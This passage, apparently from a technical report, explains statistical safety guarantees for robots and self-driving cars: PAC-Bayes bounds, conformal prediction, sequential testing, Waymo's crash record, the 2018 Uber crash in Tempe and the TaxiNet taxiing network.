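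A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2^(32,000,000) candidates, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. If the network makes no errors on a million training images, the formula gives an upper limit of 22 on its error rate, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. A limit of one in 1,000 would require 22 billion images, the kind of sample size that Russell and colleagues called prohibitive. The bound is weak because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced, including those that merely memorise the images.

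Engineers can avoid the problem by setting aside 2,995 images and testing only the finished network on them. They can't use these images for training, and they need a new set each time they retrain.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for robot controllers

When data are scarce, engineers may want to use the same sample for training and for the guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds allow this. They replace the number of candidates with a measure of how much the data changed the choice. Before seeing any data, the engineers give each possible controller a probability, which together form the prior P₀. After training they have new probabilities P, and the robot picks its controller at random according to P. With confidence 1−δ over the N training environments:

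$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

C is the average cost, such as the share of runs that end in a collision. D(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if training changed nothing and grows as P shifts towards controllers that were unlikely under P₀. If P₀ makes 50 controllers equally likely, the divergence is at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9. For 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the term added to the training cost is then at most 0.08.

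Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained controllers to make this bound as low as possible, then calculated each final guarantee from a slightly tighter version. All their guarantees have 99% confidence:

| Task | Training sample | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground robot avoiding obstacles | 100 layouts | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same robot | 1,000 layouts | 87.9% | 91.2% |
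| The same robot | 10,000 layouts | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Real drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000 simulated layouts | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The drone's guarantee covers only new layouts from the simulator. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. It also had no onboard obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

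Most of the grasping controller's neural network came from an earlier image classifier. Only the last three layers were trained on the 2,000 objects, so the rest added nothing to the divergence. Training on the bound also improved the controller, which grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78.0% for an otherwise identical network trained without the bound. But the test on new objects gives a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, shows from the test result that the true success rate is at least 77% with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when engineers cannot spare the data for a separate test set.

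A better prior also tightens the bound. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) obtains a prior from artificial environments produced by generative models, which leaves the few real environments available for computing the guarantee. Every such guarantee still depends on how engineers collected the data, as the tutorial *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) stresses.

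### Conformal prediction

To plan a path, a robot needs a safety margin more than it needs an average success rate. Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into such a margin. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it for predictions of where pedestrians will walk. With 99 pedestrians and an allowed miss rate of 5%, the calculation goes like this:

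1. Finish training the predictor, then record 99 pedestrians who were not in the training data.
2. For each one, measure the distance between the predicted position and the actual one.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at rank ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95, where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 m, the robot draws a circle with a 0.6 m radius around each new prediction. The next pedestrian will be inside the circle with at least 95% probability.

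The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution meet this assumption. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. The predictor can be a neural network of any size. It can also be inaccurate, but then the circle is large. With fewer than 19 recorded errors, the formula gives no finite radius.

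### What the 95% averages over

The 95% probability accounts for randomness in both the 99 recorded pedestrians and the new one. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, each time sampling another 99 pedestrians and a new one, the new pedestrian would be inside the circle at least 95% of the time.

In practice, engineers record 99 pedestrians once and use the same radius for thousands of others. Because samples vary, the radius covers fewer than 95% of future pedestrians in 44% of cases, and fewer than 90% in about one case in 40. Engineers can correct for this by calibrating to a stricter miss rate than they need. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) do this with 400 examples in *Robots That Ask For Help*, so they can be 99% confident that their one sample gives the rate they want.

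The guarantee also averages over everyone on the street. If one pedestrian in ten is a running child, the circle can cover 99% of the others but only 59% of the children and still cover 95% overall. A larger sample doesn't solve this. Engineers would have to calibrate separately for children, and the robot would then have to recognise them.

### Planning around pedestrians

Lindemann and colleagues built a planner that keeps the robot at a set distance from each circle and replans at every step. To keep the total risk over 20 steps at 5%, they allowed 0.25% per step. Adding up the risks is valid even if the errors at different steps are related, but it makes the circles larger than necessary. In a simulation with three pedestrians, all the predictions stayed within their limits in 498 of 500 test cases, more than the 475 needed.

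They also tested the planner on a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, and the guarantee allows five on average. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because each lasted 60 steps and the researchers lacked the data to calibrate for more than 30. They also let the planner break the distance rule slightly when it could find no other plan.

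### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a language model that plans for a robot. In one example, the instruction is to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. Calibration sets a threshold, and the robot discards every action below it. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

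In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the model knew only in part. The target was 75% success. The plans were correct in 76% of trials, and the arm completed the task in 74%. Without help, these rates were 41% and 38%. To reach the higher rates, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plans were correct 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the model receives a correct description of the objects and that the person answers correctly. It doesn't require a good language model. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks,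 up from 67%.

More recent work uses the same calculation for alarms. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and a small second network estimates from their internal state whether the current attempt will fail. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets the alarm threshold from successful attempts. This limits false alarms, because a new successful attempt will rarely exceed the threshold, but it does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

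Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) tested such alarms on real robot arms with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. For one model, an existing method scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, but an alarm that always went off would have scored 0.73. For another model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for a constant alarm. The altered data improved the alarms but did not restore the guarantee, because real conditions can still differ from the altered ones.

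### When the robot changes its own data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect how pedestrians walk. They consider this roughly true of a cautious car, but not of a robot that gets too close to someone.

Suppose engineers record pedestrians while the crossing robot drives slowly, and get a radius of 0.6 m. With this radius, the planner finds faster routes that pass closer to people. Some people now jump aside, so the errors grow to 1 m. The engineers recalibrate, and the robot keeps further away. People walk normally again, so the errors shrink and the robot moves closer. The radius and the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) depend on each other. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change in the system's own controller causes it.

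Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, using a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The predictor didn't account for this reaction. The car updated its plan over a series of rounds of 1,000 runs each, and the pedestrian was supposed to stay within the predicted region in 90% of runs. When the researchers calibrated the region's radius only once, the share fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after every round but ignored the effect of the next plan, the share was also close to zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the plan stopped changing. These failures remove the basis for the guarantee, although a pedestrian who leaves the region isn't necessarily hit.

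### Repairs and what they cost

Adaptive methods correct the radius while the robot is running. In a simple version, the robot widens the circle by 9.5 cm after every miss and narrows it by 0.5 cm after every success. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5% however people behave, as long as the radius stays within fixed limits. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields from adaptive regions as the robot moves. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the robot could go months without a miss and then have many in one foggy week.

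Engineers can also reweight the old data to resemble what the new policy will encounter, much as importance sampling does for rare crashes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this and accounts for the data's influence on the choice of policy. Reweighting works only if the old data includes the situations that the new policy will produce. If the robot has never passed within a metre of anyone, reweighting can't show how people react when it does. When the policy is updated repeatedly, each version depends on earlier observations, so the samples are no longer independent. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary weights don't explicitly account for this.

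A third option is to enlarge the margin by the most that the data could change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit κ on how strongly others react: if the robot's radius changes by 1 m, their paths change by at most κ metres. If the current radius is r and the new data give a smaller value q, the next radius is:

$$r_{\text{next}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r}{1+\kappa}$$

In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, the radius started at 8 m and κ was 0.6. The first round of data gave q = 1.31 m. The drone reduced the radius only part of the way to q, to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and the radius reached about 1 m after five rounds. In the car simulation, this method kept the pedestrian within the region at the target rate while the radius shrank. The drone study is a weaker test of safety because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and every method kept the drone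 safe in all runs.

The method requires a safe radius to start from, many new runs after each update, and a value of κ below 1, which engineers would have to establish for real pedestrians. The guarantee allows a 5% chance of an unlucky sample at every update, and these chances add up. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance to control barrier functions, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to groups of robots.

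PAC-Bayes bounds can also allow for a change in distribution. Majumdar and colleagues trained the simulated ground robot on 5,000 layouts and computed a guarantee that also covered other layouts within a set divergence, including some whose obstacles had a radius 0.11 m larger on average. The guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the robot achieved 91.8% on the larger obstacles. Training directly on these would have given a guarantee of 89.0%, so not knowing the exact conditions lowered the guarantee by about nine percentage points. The researchers could calculate the divergence because they had designed both sets of layouts, but nobody knows the divergence for a street. If grey coats never occur in the old distribution but do occur in the new one, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

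In tasks with several steps, the robot's early actions affect what the language model has to decide later, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on complete tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. As long as the correct action's probability stays above the threshold at every step, the robot or its helper chooses that action, and the task unfolds like those in the calibration data. Even a task with many steps counts as only one example. Labelling 400 such tasks took about four hours, and engineers need new ones if a change to the policy changes the situations the robot encounters.

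### A two-step proposal

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose combining guarantees for components into one for the whole machine. They think that uncertainty about the environment makes an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice, and aim for a statistical one:

$$P\big(\text{err}(\psi) \le \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta$$

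Here err(ψ) is the error in judging whether the system meets its requirement ψ. In the first step, engineers analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find risks that arise when its parts interact. In the second, they analyse the learned component separately and work out its ε and δ.

Bensalem and colleagues don't expect any network to be good enough alone, so they add a run-time monitor. It groups the network's internal responses to known examples by similarity and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if the network's response falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if the response falls in a box of wrong ones. If the response falls outside every box, the monitor treats the decision as uncertain, and the crossing robot could stop.

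The monitor needs two statistical bounds, one on the error rate inside each box and one on how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. To show, for example, that the error rate is at most one in 1,000 in each of 100 boxes, with 95% confidence for all of them together, engineers would need about 7,600 error-free examples per box, or 760,000 in total. These should be new examples, because the engineers drew the boxes around the old ones.

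Combining component guarantees also requires knowing whether the components fail together. Suppose it rains heavily 1% of the time, and the brakes are weak whenever it does and at no other time. The camera network misses one person in ten in heavy rain and nobody otherwise, so its average miss rate is 0.001. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.00001 that a miss and weak brakes coincide, but the true probability is 0.001, a hundred times higher. Bensalem and colleagues accept an average error rate for the perception system only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they want a bound for the particular image the system is processing, which is much harder to obtain from samples.

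The proposal includes no experiment and leaves the formula for combining the monitor's two bounds to future work. The monitor would also change how the robot behaves, and therefore how people react to it, so the engineers would have to collect their samples again with the monitor switched on.

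## Trials and operating records of physical machines

Every trial on a physical robot takes a person's time, because someone has to put the objects back and judge the result. Laboratories therefore work with small samples. Road fleets have much larger samples, but the failures that matter most on the road are much rarer.

### Learned robot policies in the laboratory

Vision-language-action models are too large for any of the proof methods described so far. OpenVLA, a widely used open model from 2024, has about seven billion parameters, roughly fifty times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. Shields and statistical bounds can still provide guarantees, since they treat the model as a black box. Engineers have to run the robot and count how often it succeeds to find out how well the model does its job.

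Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from the lowest to the highest true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result. At the lower limit, the arm would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.683$$

The same calculation for "18 or fewer" gives an upper limit of 0.988. The arm may therefore fail one time in 80 or nearly one time in three. (The lower limit of 72% for the drone that completed 18 of 20 flights is higher because it puts the whole 5% on one side.) More trials narrow the interval slowly:

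| Trials | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, and this is harder still to establish. If the new policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the old one in 14 of 20, that is only weak evidence that the new one is better, because two policies that both have a true success rate of 80% would differ by four or more successes in about one experiment in six.

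With differences this small, the tester can also bias the result. Someone who knows which policy is new may place the objects a little more conveniently or count a doubtful grasp as a success. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a change in the light can be mistaken for an improvement in the policy. The Toyota Research Institute guarded against both problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) by running blind trials in random order, so the tester did not know which policy was in control. Policies that had first learned many tasks succeeded more often than policies that had learned only one, were more robust, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

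### Stopping a trial early

Testers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but doing so with an ordinary significance test produces too many false positives. Suppose a tester applies a 5% test after each tenth of the planned trials and stops at the first significant result. If the two policies are equally good, the tester will report a difference about 19% of the time.

A sequential test keeps the error rate at 5% however often the tester looks. One simple version works like a series of bets on the new policy:

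1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run both policies once under the same conditions. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the pair.
3. If only the new policy succeeds, multiply the stake by 1.4. If only the old one succeeds, multiply it by 0.6.
4. Declare the new policy better if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, the two factors, 1.4 and 0.6, are equally likely and average 1, so the bets are fair. In a series of fair bets, a stake of 1 that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the new policy wins every decisive pair, the test ends after nine pairs, because 1.4⁹ ≈ 20.7. If it loses one, it needs 11 wins.

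*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a more efficient test called STEP, whose stopping point depends on the results so far and on how many trials the tester can run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to partial credit for completing part of a long task. The researchers tried such tests on existing data, including data from the Toyota trials. With up to 1,000 trials available for each comparison, the tests needed significantly fewer on average, and partial credit could reduce the number further. The reduction is largest when one policy is much better than the other.

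All these intervals and error rates apply only to the conditions of the trials. For the controller that Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues disrupted by changing the table height, a thousand trials at the original height would have given a narrow interval that was wrong for the new height.

### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

The best-known calculation for road vehicles comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their inputs: a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence of 95%. If self-driving cars have exactly this death rate λ, the probability that they cover m miles without a death is about e^(−λm).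 As with the camera network's error-free tests, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years.

Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

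Injuries are much more common than deaths. RAND testimony gives a rate of 78 per 100 million miles for 2015, so the same formula requires less than four million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. Companies have since collected hundreds of millions of miles, but only by putting the cars into service.

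### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly RAND's figure, but they do not settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and the arithmetic supports this. At the human rate that RAND used, about three people would die in 271 million miles, and the probability of no deaths would be 5.2%. Even a record with no deaths would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

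The record is long enough for less severe outcomes. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentage reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figure as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
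| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, against an expected 404. They had seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and nine with cyclists, against 65. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 against 169, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

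### The human benchmark and its critics

The expected numbers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the expected number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

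The benchmark also accounts for most of the difference between cities in how much Waymo reduces injury crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, where the human rate is 2.49.

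One objection to Waymo's injury figures is that empty cars lower them, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures fell as much as the injury figures did, which answers the objection fairly well.

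Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has local mileage figures for sober drivers alone. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. How much alcohol and distraction explain is unknown.

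Hawkins, writing for The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that an injury crash is missing, because federal rules require the company to report every one. The count of serious-injury crashes is less certain, because a crash is included only if a police report confirms the severity. If Waymo cannot obtain the report in time, it marks the case as "unknown". The category contains only three crashes, so three more would double the rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

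The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The second figure nearly matches Waymo's own 82%. Results varied widely by city, with crashes 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, explains that Waymo has to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This reliance on judgment is the weak point of the method. The study also found that the automated cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

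### What the mileage cannot show

Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software versions because splitting them by version would make the results less certain, but this can hide a bad version. If one release doubled the injury rate for ten million miles before engineers replaced it, it would cause about seven additional crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, which nobody would notice in the total. The software in today's cars also accounts for only a small part of the record.

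Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety. As an interim measure, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Waymo also found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and an NHTSA notice describes restrictions on freeway driving until new software is ready.

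These sensible precautions add conditions to φ but don't change the driving software. The later miles then come from easier conditions, while the human benchmark may still include miles driven in storms.

The record also provides little evidence about conditions that the cars have never met. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that it covers only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer but does not extend it to other places. None of its five areas gets appreciable snow, so neither the human figures nor Waymo's cover driving in snow.

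Crash statistics also count collisions without explaining them. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The statistics record a pedestrian crash, but not whether the car should have driven slowly enough to stop for children it could not see. The crossing robot's proof does not address this question either, because it assumes that nobody steps out too close.

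### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, had access to the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

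| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
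| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted that she would cross.

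The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally continues along the lane. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. The NTSB wrote that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

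The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. The car needed about 42 m to stop within these limits, so if the system had predicted correctly at that moment, the car could have stopped about 32 m before the point of impact.

By the time the software recognised the danger, it could no longer stop the car within the limits. Two design decisions then ruled out hard braking. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it braked hard only if this would avoid the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

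The last safeguard was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Two parts of φ were false that night: that people cross where there is a crosswalk, and that an attentive human is ready to take over. The requirement was also faulty, since it did not treat a slower collision as better than a faster one. A proof only that the car never drives on when it believes a pedestrian is in its path would have revealed none of these problems, because the car never held that belief.

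After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the automated system was driving.

### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on before the signals ended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and in December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

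In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to software features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the fault until a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on because the software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

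The fault was not in perception but in the requirement, which ranked "do not block priority vehicles" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Dennis's group often finds wrong priorities like this. A model checker could have found this one if Waymo's rules had been available as an explicit list, because it would have tried the combination of "the bus is signalling" and "the car is blocking the bus" whether or not the prediction software ever produced it. Road testing of the earlier release could not have revealed the fault, because that combination did not make the cars move until the prediction method changed. The crash statistics do not include the failure because nobody was hurt.

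Waymo installed corrected software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) suggest a different cause from the fault that the software corrected. The car had stopped correctly and asked a remote employee in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

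This time, the assumption that failed was that the person helping the car gives the right answer. The robots that ask for help in the study by Ren and colleagues depend on the same assumption. A remote employee may see only part of the scene and has to answer quickly, so engineers would need to measure how often such answers are wrong and include that error rate in any bound on the whole system.

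In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and school authorities had documented 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That may mean that later changes solved the problem, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. If the incidents after November came from wrong answers by remote staff, the original correction may have worked as designed without preventing any of them.

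## One aircraft taxiing system examined in several ways

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from a camera image. Boeing developed it as a prototype for research rather than service, but it has become a common test case. Different teams have searched it for failures, proved properties of it, calculated how often it fails and added run-time protection, so their methods can be compared on one task.

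### The taxiing task

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the angle θ between its heading and the centreline, in degrees. A simple controller then sets the steering. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use this rule:

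$$\text{steering angle} = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

If the aircraft is 5 m to one side of the line and points 10° away from it, the controller steers 3.7 + 4.4 = 8.1° back towards the line. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Some studies require only that it stay on the pavement, whose edge they place 8 m or 10 m from the centreline. The networks differ too. Katz and colleagues analysed one that reads greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a 24-layer network that reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions because they analysed different networks, not because they used different methods.

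### Failures in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected TaxiNet to the flight simulator X-Plane and searched for conditions that made it fail. Each run lasted 30 seconds. A program picked the starting position, heading, time of day, clouds and rain at random. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, it had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then had to stay there:

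$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|p| \le 1.5)$$

In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The researchers who ran the search did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they had to work out the causes from the results. They found three main ones:

- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- About 1,450 m along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. The aircraft veered off the runway there.
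- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture.

The third cause was only a guess at first, so they switched off shadows in the simulator and repeated the runs. The erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement in every run that had failed, so all the failures came from the network.

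Retraining helped considerably:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network usually stayed on the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the researchers added intersection images to an existing training set and continued training, but the success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

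These percentages depend on the mix of conditions in the test. Real aircraft rarely start taxiing 8 m off the line and 30° askew, so the percentages can be used to compare networks but not to predict how often an aircraft would fail in service.

### A generator in place of the camera

Proving something about the whole loop requires knowing which images the camera can produce at each position. Katz and colleagues approximated these images with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and one to distinguish them from the training images. Their generator takes p, θ and two other numbers, z, which account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of runway.

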